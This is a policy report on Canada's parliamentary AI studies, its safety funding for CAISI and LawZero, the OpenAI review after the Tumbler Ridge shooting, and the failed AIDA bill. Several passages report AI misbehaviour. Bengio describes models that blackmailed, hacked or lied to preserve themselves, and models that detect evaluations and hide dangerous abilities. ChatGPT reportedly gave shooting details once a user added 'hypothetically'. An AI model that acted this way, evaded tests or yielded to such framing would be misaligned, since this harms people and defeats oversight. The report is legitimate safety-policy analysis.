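The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology adopted its motion on 22 September, five days after the ethics committee, and resumed the study in June. Its hearings included the most direct exchange so far on whether Canada will get a general AI law. On 15 June, Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc told Solomon that the government's new AI strategy did a lot to promote the industry but contained nothing on oversight. He asked whether a bill would follow, like the part of Bill C-27 that contained AIDA. Solomon did not promise a general AI bill and instead cited the strategy's targets for jobs and adoption. When Ste-Marie followed up about protecting creators, Solomon pointed to Bill C-34 and to the privacy bill, C-36, which he had tabled that day.

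The heritage committee reported in April 2026. According to *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (Karadeglija, 2026), its main demands were that AI-generated content carry standard, visible labels, and that developers disclose more about the copyrighted works they train on and get each creator's permission before using a work. If the committee requested a government response, that response was due around mid-August.

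Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who had testified in the study, sharply criticised the permission rule. Geist (2026), in *AI Without Canada*, points out that the European Union lets developers mine published works unless the owner objects, and that Japan and Singapore are more permissive still. He predicts that developers would leave Canadian works out, much as Meta blocked news in Canada rather than pay for links to it. He attributes the recommendation to the witness list, on which most of the 43 names came from rights organisations, cultural industry associations and their allies. Geist has taken a side in this dispute, but his point about witnesses applies to any study, because members can only weigh the evidence they have asked for.

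Two more Commons committees studied other aspects of AI. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research (2026) needed a new budget in February because its study had grown beyond the original plan. According to HeadTopics' *MPs Told AI Worsens Domestic Abuse, Deepfakes and Medical Gender Bias*, the status of women committee spent four weeks on domestic abuse, sexualised deepfakes and medical software that underdiagnoses heart disease in women.

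In the Senate, the human rights committee looked mainly at work and discrimination. Its members found AI's overall effect on jobs inconclusive, according to the summary in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They were more confident that AI may reduce entry-level openings for young people, and they criticised workplace surveillance and the lack of meaningful ways to hold anyone accountable. The transport and communications committee has been studying AI regulation. In his 21 April statement to that committee, reproduced in *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, Geist (2026) discussed privacy, copyright and a proposed AI Transparency Act.

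### The Senate's call for testing and a regulator

The Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology has gone furthest on safety. Its interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity*, published on 18 June 2026, contains seven recommendations. In Recommendation 5, the committee asks the government to "urgently develop and implement a comprehensive legal framework regulating AI". The other six deal with matters such as AI literacy, job losses and control over Canadian data.

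The senators want this framework to include a "rigorous, risk-based, pre-deployment testing and regulatory enforcement regime". The demands on a developer would rise with the danger of the system, and testing would come before anyone outside the company could use it. Because the senators paired testing with enforcement, they evidently had a legal obligation in mind, rather than a voluntary code like that of 2023. But they did not specify which systems developers would have to test and for which dangers, who would run the tests, or what would happen to a system that failed. A model that a developer used only internally might never count as deployed.

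An "independent, arms-length regulatory authority" would implement and enforce the rules. "Arm's length" normally means that ministers appoint the authority's leaders but do not direct their decisions in individual cases. Elsewhere in the report, the Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology describes a single national body, similar to the Digital Safety Commission that Bill C-34 would create but also responsible for other AI policy. The senators noted that C-34 covers chatbots and is not a comprehensive framework, and they considered it "critical" to address the other uses and risks of AI.

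Recommendation 5 also rests on the precautionary principle, which Canada has applied mostly in environmental law. Under this principle, a government facing a risk of serious or irreversible harm should not delay a decision just because the science is uncertain. This may be the most consequential part of the recommendation, because experts disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced AI and may still disagree when the decision has to be made. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told the senators that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" of digital beings more intelligent than people. Under the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is a reason to require tests now. A critic would answer that the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction. The senators set no limit on it beyond asking for rules that are flexible and based on risk.

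The rest of the recommendation is easier to agree with than the earlier parts but harder to turn into law. The senators want the framework to modernise the privacy and access-to-information statutes, fit with existing standards, involve continuing consultation and respond quickly to new technology. Consultation makes it harder to respond quickly, and the senators seem to have known this, since their conclusion discusses the difficulty of balance. Parts of the report are more of a survey than a plan. For example, its list of foreign laws that might inspire Canada includes California's SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

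The committee also did little to publicise this recommendation. Its news release led with the labour market and mentioned neither compulsory testing nor a new regulator. Even if the Senate had demanded a government response on the day of publication, ministers would have had until mid-November.

The final report is due by 31 December 2026, unless the Senate extends the deadline. The senators have listed emergency planning for superintelligence among the subjects for later phases, along with jobs, data sovereignty and beneficial uses of AI. The report would be far more useful to bill drafters if the senators specified which models to test, and for what, than if they made another general appeal for balance.

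### Whether any recommendation reached a bill

The government introduced C-34 on 10 June and C-36 on 15 June, so neither bill can be a response to the report the social affairs committee published on 18 June. The senators wrote that they were "encouraged" by how far C-34 matched their recommendations. Officials could have picked up ideas from the public hearings, which had been running since February, but much of C-34 has an older source. As the senators noted, it takes up provisions from Bill C-63, an online harms bill from the previous Parliament.

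The heritage committee's demand for labels has moved slightly closer to law, though it is still some distance from a bill. In July the government opened a consultation on AI transparency that covered deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026). The consultation came three months after the committee's report, and after Geist had urged both the industry committee and the Senate transport committee to support a transparency law. The committees arguably helped keep the subject under discussion.

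On copyright, the government has offered the cultural sector funding and an advisory role. When Ste-Marie asked how it would protect creators whose works AI models use, Solomon mentioned $50 million for creators who use AI and a planned advisory group on culture. Legree reported in November that the government had appointed a council on AI and culture, whose members included the chief executive of a music publishers' group. Music Publishers Canada had been one of the heritage committee's witnesses.

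No bill yet includes a duty to test AI systems. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed to the status of women committee that MPs amend C-34 to require companies behind generative AI to demonstrate that they had tested their systems and safeguards. C-34 had not yet become law, so MPs could still make the change. Because the bill is about online services, the requirement would probably cover chatbots more easily than an unreleased frontier model.

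Older studies have had very different outcomes. In May 2006 the same Senate social affairs committee called for a national mental health commission, and Stephen Harper's government set one up in 2007. This was quick partly because the commission was a publicly funded non-profit with no power over anyone, so it did not need its own Act. In February 2018 the Commons ethics committee recommended letting the privacy commissioner issue orders and fines under PIPEDA, but nearly nine years later the commissioner still lacks those powers. A willing minister may act quickly on a recommendation for money or a new institution, but legal force over companies requires a bill, which may die, as C-27 did.

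### Information, agreement and repetition

The best argument for more studies is that MPs and senators need to understand AI before they regulate it. Geist made a version of this argument to the industry committee on 23 March, appearing alongside Yoshua Bengio. *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026), the statement he published afterwards, calls the pressure to act quickly "understandable but risky" and describes C-27 as a product of that pressure. Hearings can expose weak ideas while they are still easy to drop.

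Committee studies also put facts and commitments on the public record. At the June hearing, Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, pointed out that only $50 million of the strategy's $2.3 billion, about 2 per cent, would go to CAISI. She also pressed Solomon on why cybersecurity was not a main part of the strategy. Solomon disclosed in reply that Canada had access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with possible uses in cyberattacks, through the company's program for selected governments and organisations. An MP can now ask what Canadian officials found when they examined the model.

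There is also some agreement across party lines. The social affairs committee, which includes a Conservative and senators from several non-partisan groups, endorsed a regulator with enforcement powers. The agreement might not survive a detailed bill, because members who support "a comprehensive framework" may disagree about what it should cover. In the committee's news release, the deputy chair, Sharon Burey, wrote about existential threats from superhuman AI, while the Conservative, Yonah Martin, wrote about unemployment.

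One objection to these studies is that the committees repeat each other, and the witness lists support this. Geist testified to at least four committees between the autumn of 2025 and May 2026. Bengio appeared before senators on 12 March and before MPs eleven days later. Tessari L'Allié spoke to the Commons ethics committee in January and to the Senate social affairs committee in February. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported that two Commons committees took evidence on AI on 2 February, one from the privacy commissioner and the other from Solomon. Solomon appeared before the ethics committee three days later.

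Some repetition is reasonable, because each committee has its own members to inform and its own angle, but the gaps are harder to excuse. None of the social affairs committee's 29 witnesses came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Cohere, and none of these companies sent a written submission. The senators therefore recommended testing frontier models without questioning the people who build and test them. They also suggested that other committees might be better suited to study defence and national security, but none of the eight committees in the table specialises in either field. Hinton and other witnesses raised the possibility that AI could help someone build a weapon, but no committee made this its main subject.

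The complaint that studies postpone decisions is less convincing, because the government introduced C-34 and C-36 without waiting for the industry, ethics or social affairs committees to finish. A minister who doesn't want a general AI law can cite unfinished studies as an excuse, but can just as easily cite a consultation or a strategy. The real drawback is that MPs who spend hours hearing familiar witnesses have less time to question developers or work through amendments to bills.

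### A permanent committee on AI

Legree describes the MPs interested in a standing committee on AI as already "engulfed" by studies of AI's effects on different industries and groups of people. A standing committee lasts from one session to the next, whereas the House appoints a special committee for a particular task, usually with an end date.

The House could create the committee by amending its Standing Orders, which requires a majority vote but not an Act. It did this in May 2021, when MPs adopted a private member's motion from Liberal MP Kirsty Duncan to establish a committee on science and research from the start of the next Parliament. That committee is one of the eight that have studied AI.

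A permanent AI committee could fix some of the problems described above. Its members and analysts would build knowledge instead of starting from basic definitions each time, and they could recall the same officials every few months to check on earlier promises. The House could also send AI bills to the committee, so that members who had heard the evidence could amend the text, a power the present studies mostly lack.

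Much would depend on the mandate. If the other committees kept their own AI studies, the new committee would simply be the ninth to study AI. If it took over all AI issues, it would spend much of its time on copyright, jobs and deepfakes, since those subjects have the most organised witnesses. If its mandate named the safety of advanced AI and the oversight of CAISI, it would have work that no other committee is doing. It would still have no power to make a developer test a model or to compel Sam Altman to come to Ottawa.

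## Paying for safety research and testing by consent

The quickest way for a government to act on AI safety is to fund work on it. Canada has committed $102 million to CAISI since 2024, and in September 2026 it promised $150 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Neither organisation can compel a company to do anything. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, CAISI had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could examine, and nine months later no findings have appeared.

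### How Parliament approves the money

A budget announces spending but does not authorise it. To seek approval, the government tables main estimates, which list what each department wants for the year beginning 1 April, and later adds supplementary estimates for anything new. Commons committees can question ministers and officials about the figures. They can approve, cut or reject an item but cannot raise it, and if they have not reported on the main estimates by 31 May, they are treated as having done so. MPs then approve the spending by passing appropriation bills, usually in June, December and March. A government that lost one of these votes would normally fall, so its own MPs rarely rebel.

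An MP can't increase the budget of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) but can ask how its money was spent. CAISI is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, and Parliament votes money to the department as a whole. Unless a member asks about CAISI, the House may approve its funding without anyone mentioning it.

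Departments fund research through grants or contributions. A grant goes to an eligible recipient, with few conditions afterwards. A contribution comes with an agreement about what the recipient will do, and the department can demand reports and audit the accounts. For example, the government could use such an agreement to require researchers to publish their results.

These conditions bind only those who take the money, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not need Canadian research grants. Ottawa has more leverage over Cohere, in which it plans to take a stake of up to $1.6 billion, and over any company that wants to sell it software. Bengio told senators on 12 March that procurement gives the government "huge leverage". A department could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not examined, but the developer could turn down the contract and keep selling to everyone else in Canada.

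### CAISI

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). It has no Act of its own, so it has no legal power to demand documents or enter premises, and a minister could close it without asking Parliament. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, gives the institute's initial budget as $50 million over five years.

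Most of CAISI's research happens outside the institute. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs one stream, in which academics propose the projects. It announced ten small, speculative projects in June 2025 and two longer ones that November, one on fake evidence in the courts and the other on models that work badly for speakers of minority dialects. This stream awarded $2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). In the other stream, the government chooses the subjects and the National Research Council, the federal science agency, takes part. CAISI had started 13 of these projects by the time of the briefing, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous AI agents and ways of evaluating models.

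The briefing gives no headcount. It mentions a dedicated office that handles policy and international work, while partners such as Amii, an AI institute in Edmonton, have much of the technical expertise. Amii built a five-person trust and safety team after CAISI's launch, according to *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026). An MP who wanted to know how many people in Ottawa can test a frontier model would have to submit a written question.

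CAISI does much of its testing with sister institutes abroad. It is a founding member of an international network covering ten jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan. In February 2025 the network published joint test results at a summit in Paris. CAISI also joined evaluations led by Singapore and Britain, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. This is a sensible focus for a small institute in a country of immigrants, because safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in languages that developers have tested less. CAISI and Australia lead the network's research on synthetic content (AI-made images, audio and text).

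Britain is its closest partner. In July 2025 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute agreed a $1 million partnership to fund research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The two governments renewed their wider agreement on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and the use of intelligence-sharing channels for sensitive reports. The two sides agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Working with Britain may still be Canada's cheapest way to learn about frontier models, since the British institute has more experience testing them.

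CAISI has published little under its own name. Its website has a research agenda on synthetic content, which it wrote with the network, and a first blog post, dated 8 July 2026, on what information AI evaluators should share. Judging by the projects ISED lists, relatively little of the research concerns loss of control or weapons. The work on autonomous agents and evaluation methods comes closest.

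The government has since given CAISI more to do. The June 2026 AI strategy added $50 million, and in November Solomon said that CAISI looks at "model testing, model evaluations, model release, and incident reporting" (quoted in Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). Developers still do not have to disclose their incidents or release plans.

On 3 December Solomon announced another $2 million, for research on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and making AI agents more secure. Global News (2026) reported that the announcement came days after an apparent attack on a federal export-control system affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

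### The review of OpenAI

The review began with a video call between Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March 2026. In a letter the previous week, OpenAI had offered better detection and a direct line to police, but no outside examination. Solomon had complained that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for keeping these promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

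After the call, Solomon announced that Altman would supply a report on OpenAI's new systems for spotting dangerous users. Altman had also agreed to recheck previously flagged accounts under the new standards and pass any missed cases to the RCMP. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported that Solomon would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and advise his office. OpenAI confirmed the conversation, but its spokesperson did not specifically confirm the recheck when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

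It was never quite clear what CAISI was supposed to examine. Global News referred to the model, whereas The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* referred to the company's new safety protocols. Protocols set out what OpenAI's software and staff do about a dangerous user, so reading them would not reveal whether ChatGPT discusses shotgun attacks with anyone who adds the word "hypothetically". It did so for Van Rootselaar, according to the *Mother Jones* account summarised in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). CAISI could look for that weakness with an ordinary ChatGPT account, but it needs OpenAI's consent to examine things outsiders can't see, such as internal thresholds, logs and unreleased models.

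On 10 April, at a Liberal convention in Montreal, Solomon said that CAISI now had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Twenty days later he said that CAISI was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). He described the talks as "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". He has not published the terms of access, and there is no sign of the report.

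In late September, *Mother Jones* described the chats. Solomon said the article raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs, and that he had not known what the conversations contained, according to ABC Color's *Canadá cuestiona a OpenAI sobre chats de autora de la matanza* (2026). He had asked CAISI to advise him more than six months earlier. The magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, had asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, which anyone assessing the company's protocols would also need to know. OpenAI declined to answer any of his questions.

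The silence may have innocent explanations. OpenAI had given the second account to the police, who were investigating a mass murder, and it was facing lawsuits in which anything it told Ottawa might be used against it. Publishing its exact thresholds could help people stay just below them. CAISI may also have advised Solomon privately, which was all he had asked it to do. But if so, neither Parliament nor the public can tell whether the review achieved anything.

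The privacy commissioners' investigation of ChatGPT was also slow, but the federal commissioner can compel evidence under PIPEDA, and the investigation ended in published findings.

### The voluntary code

In 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, launched a voluntary code for AI companies to fill the gap until Parliament passed AIDA. The code is still in place almost two years after that bill died.

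Signatories commit to six outcomes: safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, robustness and accountability. Some measures are quite specific. For example, developers agree to test a system in a variety of ways before release and to have people attack it to find weaknesses. However, no inspector checks whether signatories run these tests, and there is no fine for skipping them. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might conceivably break the law on misleading advertising, but it could avoid that risk by not advertising its compliance at all.

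Most of the signatories are also the wrong organizations for this purpose. The AI Governance Tracker's list includes a bank (CIBC), Mastercard, Salesforce, IBM and two research institutes. Cohere is the only one listed whose main business is building large language models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are not on the list.

### LawZero

LawZero, which Bengio launched in 2025, aims to build a different kind of AI. Canada's share of the money promised in September is $150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Karadeglija reported in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026) that Solomon, when asked whether Canada was leading on AI safety, cited this investment as a "very leading" role.

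Bengio told senators that AI systems can have goals that conflict with their instructions, and that companies don't know how to fix this. He said that in experiments, models had been willing to blackmail people, hack computers or lie to preserve themselves. He blamed the race between companies for the lack of work on safer designs.

His alternative is called Scientist AI. Developers reward today's models partly for getting results, then let them act for a user by running code or sending messages. Scientist AI would instead try to explain what it observes and estimate how likely a given statement is to be true, and how uncertain that estimate is. It would not act or pursue goals. It could be used to check an ordinary AI agent. Before each of the agent's actions, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and separate software would block the action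 if that probability was above a set limit.

This idea is attractive because a system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. It is unclear whether LawZero can build one good enough to judge the plans of a much more capable agent. The check would also slow agents down and sometimes block harmless actions, so a company racing its competitors might not want it. Bengio concedes that safer AI would not stop people from abusing the power it gives them. He also thinks Canada probably lacks the resources to build safe frontier AI alone, which helps explain the partnership with Germany.

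LawZero is a riskier use of public money than CAISI. It could produce a method that developers everywhere adopt, which no Canadian statute could achieve, or it could produce interesting papers that developers don't use.

### Safety's share of the AI budget

The government launched its AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026 with an initial $2.7 billion, according to Gowling WLG. Its main aims are to get more Canadians using AI and to build up the domestic industry.

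| Safety commitment | Announced | Amount | Size relative to $2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, initial funding | 2024 | $50 million | 1.9% |
| CAISI, under AI for All | June 2026 | $50 million | 1.9% |
| LawZero, Canadian share | September 2026 | $150 million | 5.6% |
| CAISI, cyber defence | December 2026 | $2 million | 0.07% |

Only the June money is part of the strategy's initial sum. CAISI's share of that sum is about 2 per cent, as it was of the smaller total Dancho used in committee. The four commitments together come to $252 million, equal to a little over 9 per cent of the strategy's size.

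The percentages can mislead, because computing hardware costs far more than researchers do, and $50 million pays for a lot of research. A more telling comparison is that Canada has promised LawZero 50% more than CAISI's two main grants combined. LawZero is a bet on future technology, while CAISI is the only federal body whose main job is to find out what current models can do.

### Whether research should come first

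Supporters of putting research first can point out that nobody yet knows how to write a good test. Bengio told senators that the most advanced models appear to recognise when they are being tested and act so as to pass, possibly hiding dangerous abilities. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that he chairs, similarly concluded that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). If Parliament wrote today's tests into an Act, a dangerous model might pass them, and its developer could then advertise it as meeting the legal standard.

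Funding is also faster than legislation. The government can announce a research programme within days of an attack and pay for it through the next estimates, whereas a bill can die after years in Parliament, as C-27 did. Funding works wherever the developers are based. Companies may be franker with scientists they have invited than with inspectors who can fine them. Canada had no legal power to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but got it by joining the company's own programme.

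But Anthropic could presumably end that access. Voluntary testing works best with companies that have little to hide or want the government to think well of them, and it is likely to fail when a finding would cost the company a lot of money. Suppose CAISI discovered that a new model could guide an amateur through making a virus. CAISI could warn the developer and the minister, but the developer could still release the model. The minister would then have to rely on persuasion or start drafting a bill.

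Waiting for information before regulating can also become circular. Solomon said in April that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate", referring to what OpenAI would disclose about Tumbler Ridge. But without regulation, OpenAI decides how much he sees. In November, he defended Canada's record by noting that nobody can release an AI medical device without approval. That rule takes the opposite approach, since manufacturers must give the regulator their evidence before they can sell the device.

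Bengio's own organisation is receiving the research money, but he told senators that Canada must work on policy and science together. He recommended European and Californian rules as starting points. He thinks companies should not be allowed to deploy their systems unless they can give strong scientific assurances that the systems are safe.

Much of this disagreement depends on what a law would require. If it set a pass mark, Parliament would need a reliable test first, and the case for waiting would be strong. But if it required developers to document the dangers they had looked for, disclose the results and let outsiders check them, the science could improve while the law was in force, and researchers would have much better material.

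The minister could make CAISI more useful without a new Act. He could have it routinely publish the information MPs now have to request through written questions, along with the terms on which it got access to each model.

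## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: what it would have required and why it died

François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, whose first two parts would have rewritten privacy law for business. By late 2023 the government wanted AIDA to make companies test the safeguards on systems like ChatGPT before offering them to Canadians. A House of Commons committee had the bill for twenty months but never reached AIDA.

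### The bill of June 2022

AIDA covered private companies that designed, developed, offered or ran AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It exempted federal institutions and anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Most of its duties applied only to "high-impact systems", which the bill left cabinet to define later by regulation.

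According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a company would first have had to work out whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether they worked. It would have had to keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. If the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm", a term to be defined by regulations, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. The bill did not expressly require anyone to test a system before release.

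The bill's definition of "harm" covered only what happens to individuals: injury to body or mind, damaged property and financial loss. An attack with an AI-designed virus would have qualified because it injures individuals, but damage to an election would not have.

The minister could demand a company's records and, with reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the rules, order an audit at the company's expense. After the audit, the minister could order the company to fix the problems. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or offering it. The minister could also appoint an AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the minister's own department, with whatever powers the minister chose to delegate.

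A company that failed in its duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater, unless it could show that it had exercised due diligence. AIDA also created three more serious crimes:

- building or using AI with personal information that the person knew or believed someone had obtained illegally
- making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about it, if the harm then occurred
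- making a system available in order to defraud the public, if someone then suffered a substantial loss

For the Act's three criminal offences, a company could have faced a fine of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, and an individual up to five years less a day in prison. But a developer that recklessly released a dangerous model would not have committed any of these offences if the model happened to cause no harm.

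### The rewrite of November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Champagne introduced AIDA. The Bloc MP Sébastien Lemire later told the House that the bill was "outdated as soon as it was introduced". Champagne promised changes in September 2023, and on 28 November he sent the committee draft amendments with a guide to them (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023)).

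The amendments replaced the missing definition of "high-impact" with a list of seven uses:

1. employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion
2. decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order
3. biometric identification, and judging behaviour or state of mind from biometric data
4. moderating and ranking online content
5. health care and emergency services
6. decisions by courts and tribunals
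7. police work

Cabinet could change the list after considering factors such as the severity of the likely harm and whether another law already covered it. Commenting on an earlier outline, the lawyer Barry Sookman had complained that the government would not specify how much risk made a system high-impact (Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*). The November text avoided the need for a threshold by covering every system intended for a listed use, with lighter obligations where the risk was low.

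None of the seven uses involves weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Those dangers could have come under a new category, the "general-purpose system", which meant AI designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, including ones its developers had not thought of. Before a company first offered such a system, it would have had to:

- follow rules on the data used to develop the system
- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use
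- set up measures to assess and mitigate the resulting risks
- test whether the mitigation measures were effective
- build in features that let people oversee the system
- describe its capabilities, limitations and risks in plain language
- make best efforts to ensure that the public could identify its output as AI-generated
- take any other measures that regulations required
- have a qualified third party assess its compliance with all of these requirements

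The requirement to test mitigation measures was a real testing duty, and the amendments would have applied it to high-impact systems as well. If OpenAI had trained a model to refuse requests for help planning a shooting, the company would have had to check whether the refusals worked. A thorough test might have found the weakness that *Mother Jones* later described.

The testing duty covered a company's safeguards, but did not explicitly require the company to find out what a model could do without them. The amendments set no pass mark and did not prohibit a company from releasing a system after a bad result. The outside assessor would have had to judge whether the company had complied, but might only have confirmed that the company ran the tests, without repeating any of them. Cabinet could have filled some of these gaps by regulation, although the testing requirement was the only one of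 the nine that did not mention regulations.

Anyone running a general-purpose system would also have had to keep testing its safeguards after release. If a company changed a system enough to alter its risks, the law would have treated it as a new system, and the pre-release duties would have applied again. This matters for chatbots, which companies update constantly.

The rule on incidents was strict. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that its system had led to serious harm, even indirectly, would have had to investigate. If the suspicion was correct, the operator would have had to report to the Commissioner and shut the system down until it had put better safeguards in place. Read literally, this could have forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline after the Tumbler Ridge shooting if the company had concluded that the chatbot contributed to it. But the amendments would not have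 required OpenAI to call the police when it banned the shooter's account.

The Commissioner also gained powers that the minister no longer had to delegate. During an audit, the Commissioner could enter business premises, copy data and test a system directly. An audit required reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so the Commissioner could not test systems routinely. The minister could request an audit, but the Commissioner could refuse with written reasons. The Commissioner would still have worked in the minister's department, and only the minister could order a company to withdraw a system.

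One change weakened the bill by removing the duties that applied to designing and developing AI. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), which merges the old and new wording, shows that the duties would instead begin when a company put a system on the market or into commercial use. The department explained that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, and said this matched European law. A developer could therefore probably have experimented with a dangerous model on its own computers without these duties applying.

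### Thirty-four meetings

On 28 November 2022 the Speaker ruled that MPs would vote on AIDA separately from the rest of the bill at second reading. AIDA had no clear link to the bill's privacy parts beyond a broad theme and one shared definition, according to the ruling on openparliament.ca (2022). On 24 April 2023 MPs approved the privacy parts by 205 votes to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112. Both then went to the industry committee as a single bill.

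The committee started work five months later and held 34 meetings on the bill, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. Harms from AI came up in 65 per cent of the meetings that the law firm Gowling WLG analysed for Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024). The committee finished hearing witnesses in February 2024 and began reviewing the bill clause by clause on 8 April.

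The committee got stuck on clause 2, which contained the new privacy Act. The government wanted a tribunal that would hear appeals from the privacy commissioner's decisions and decide whether to impose penalties. The Conservatives wanted the commissioner to impose penalties directly. In a motion he later withdrew, the Conservative Rick Perkins accused the Liberals of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings. Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, replied in the House that opposition members had filibustered too.

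At its last meeting on the bill, on 26 September 2024, the committee was still debating clause 2, according to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024), while AIDA was clause 39. The NDP's Brian Masse believed there were more than 240 proposed amendments, and Gowling WLG counted 11 that the committee had considered. In November the committee put the bill off until at least February 2025.

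On 10 December, Masse made a last attempt to save the privacy half of the bill, with a motion allowing the committee to split it. The debate, reproduced in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024), lasted 45 minutes and ended without a vote when time ran out. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued, ending the session and killing every unfinished government bill.

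### Consultation, independence and bundling

Few people outside the government defended AIDA as written. Attard-Frost (2025) argues in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that officials developed AIDA mainly behind closed doors with a select group of industry representatives. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted Parliament to rethink it around human, labour and privacy rights. The Assembly of First Nations warned that the government would probably face a lawsuit for failing to consult First Nations. In April 2024, 23 organisations called on the government to withdraw AIDA, consult the public and redraft it. They included Amnesty International's Canadian section, a public-sector union, the right-leaning Macdonald-Laurier Institute and a firearms group.

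*Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that the government had promised to consult before writing the regulations and again on the draft. These consultations would have helped companies and charities influence the details, but only after Parliament had settled who would enforce the law and what counted as harm.

Others objected to placing the Commissioner in the industry department, which also promotes the AI industry. Champagne's guide acknowledged the concern about a conflict of interest. In response, he proposed writing the Commissioner's powers into the Act and requiring an annual public report. These measures would have made interference easier to see but done little to prevent it.

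Both business and civil liberties groups objected to combining AI and privacy in one bill. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce wanted to separate the two so that the privacy parts could move ahead while Parliament studied AI properly, according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. CIPPIC wanted separate scrutiny for each subject. Lamoureux argued that splitting the bill might stop one half from passing, but the bill stayed together and neither half passed.

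### Leaving the substance to regulations

AIDA was a framework law, which sets general duties and leaves much of their content to regulations. AI startup founders told The Logic they were worried about the lack of detail, given that fines could reach $10 million or more. Civil society groups also found the bill too vague, and the Canadian Union of Public Employees still called it a "deeply flawed legislative framework" after the amendments.

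The government replied that technology changes faster than Parliament can amend an Act. Its guide compared the list of high-impact uses to the lists under the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act, which regulations can also change. This is a good argument for leaving a list to cabinet, but a weaker one for giving MPs no list, as the original bill did, because they could not know whether they were voting to regulate hiring software, chatbots or both.

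The release of ChatGPT offered some support both for leaving details to regulations and for putting them in the bill. Cabinet could have written criteria for high-impact systems that covered chatbots, without waiting for another bill, and might have required testing as one of the measures to reduce risk. But the government evidently thought that regulations were not enough, because within eighteen months of introducing the bill it asked Parliament to add a new category of system and new duties.

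Champagne also argued, correctly, that delay would leave AI unregulated "for many more years". But passing AIDA would not have filled the gap quickly either. The government planned to spend six months consulting on regulations, twelve drafting them, three consulting on the draft and three bringing them into force, according to the law firm Bennett Jones (Burns, Gittens and colleagues). If AIDA had received royal assent in December 2024, the first regulations would have been due this month. Even then, the government meant to devote the first years to education and voluntary compliance, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault noted.

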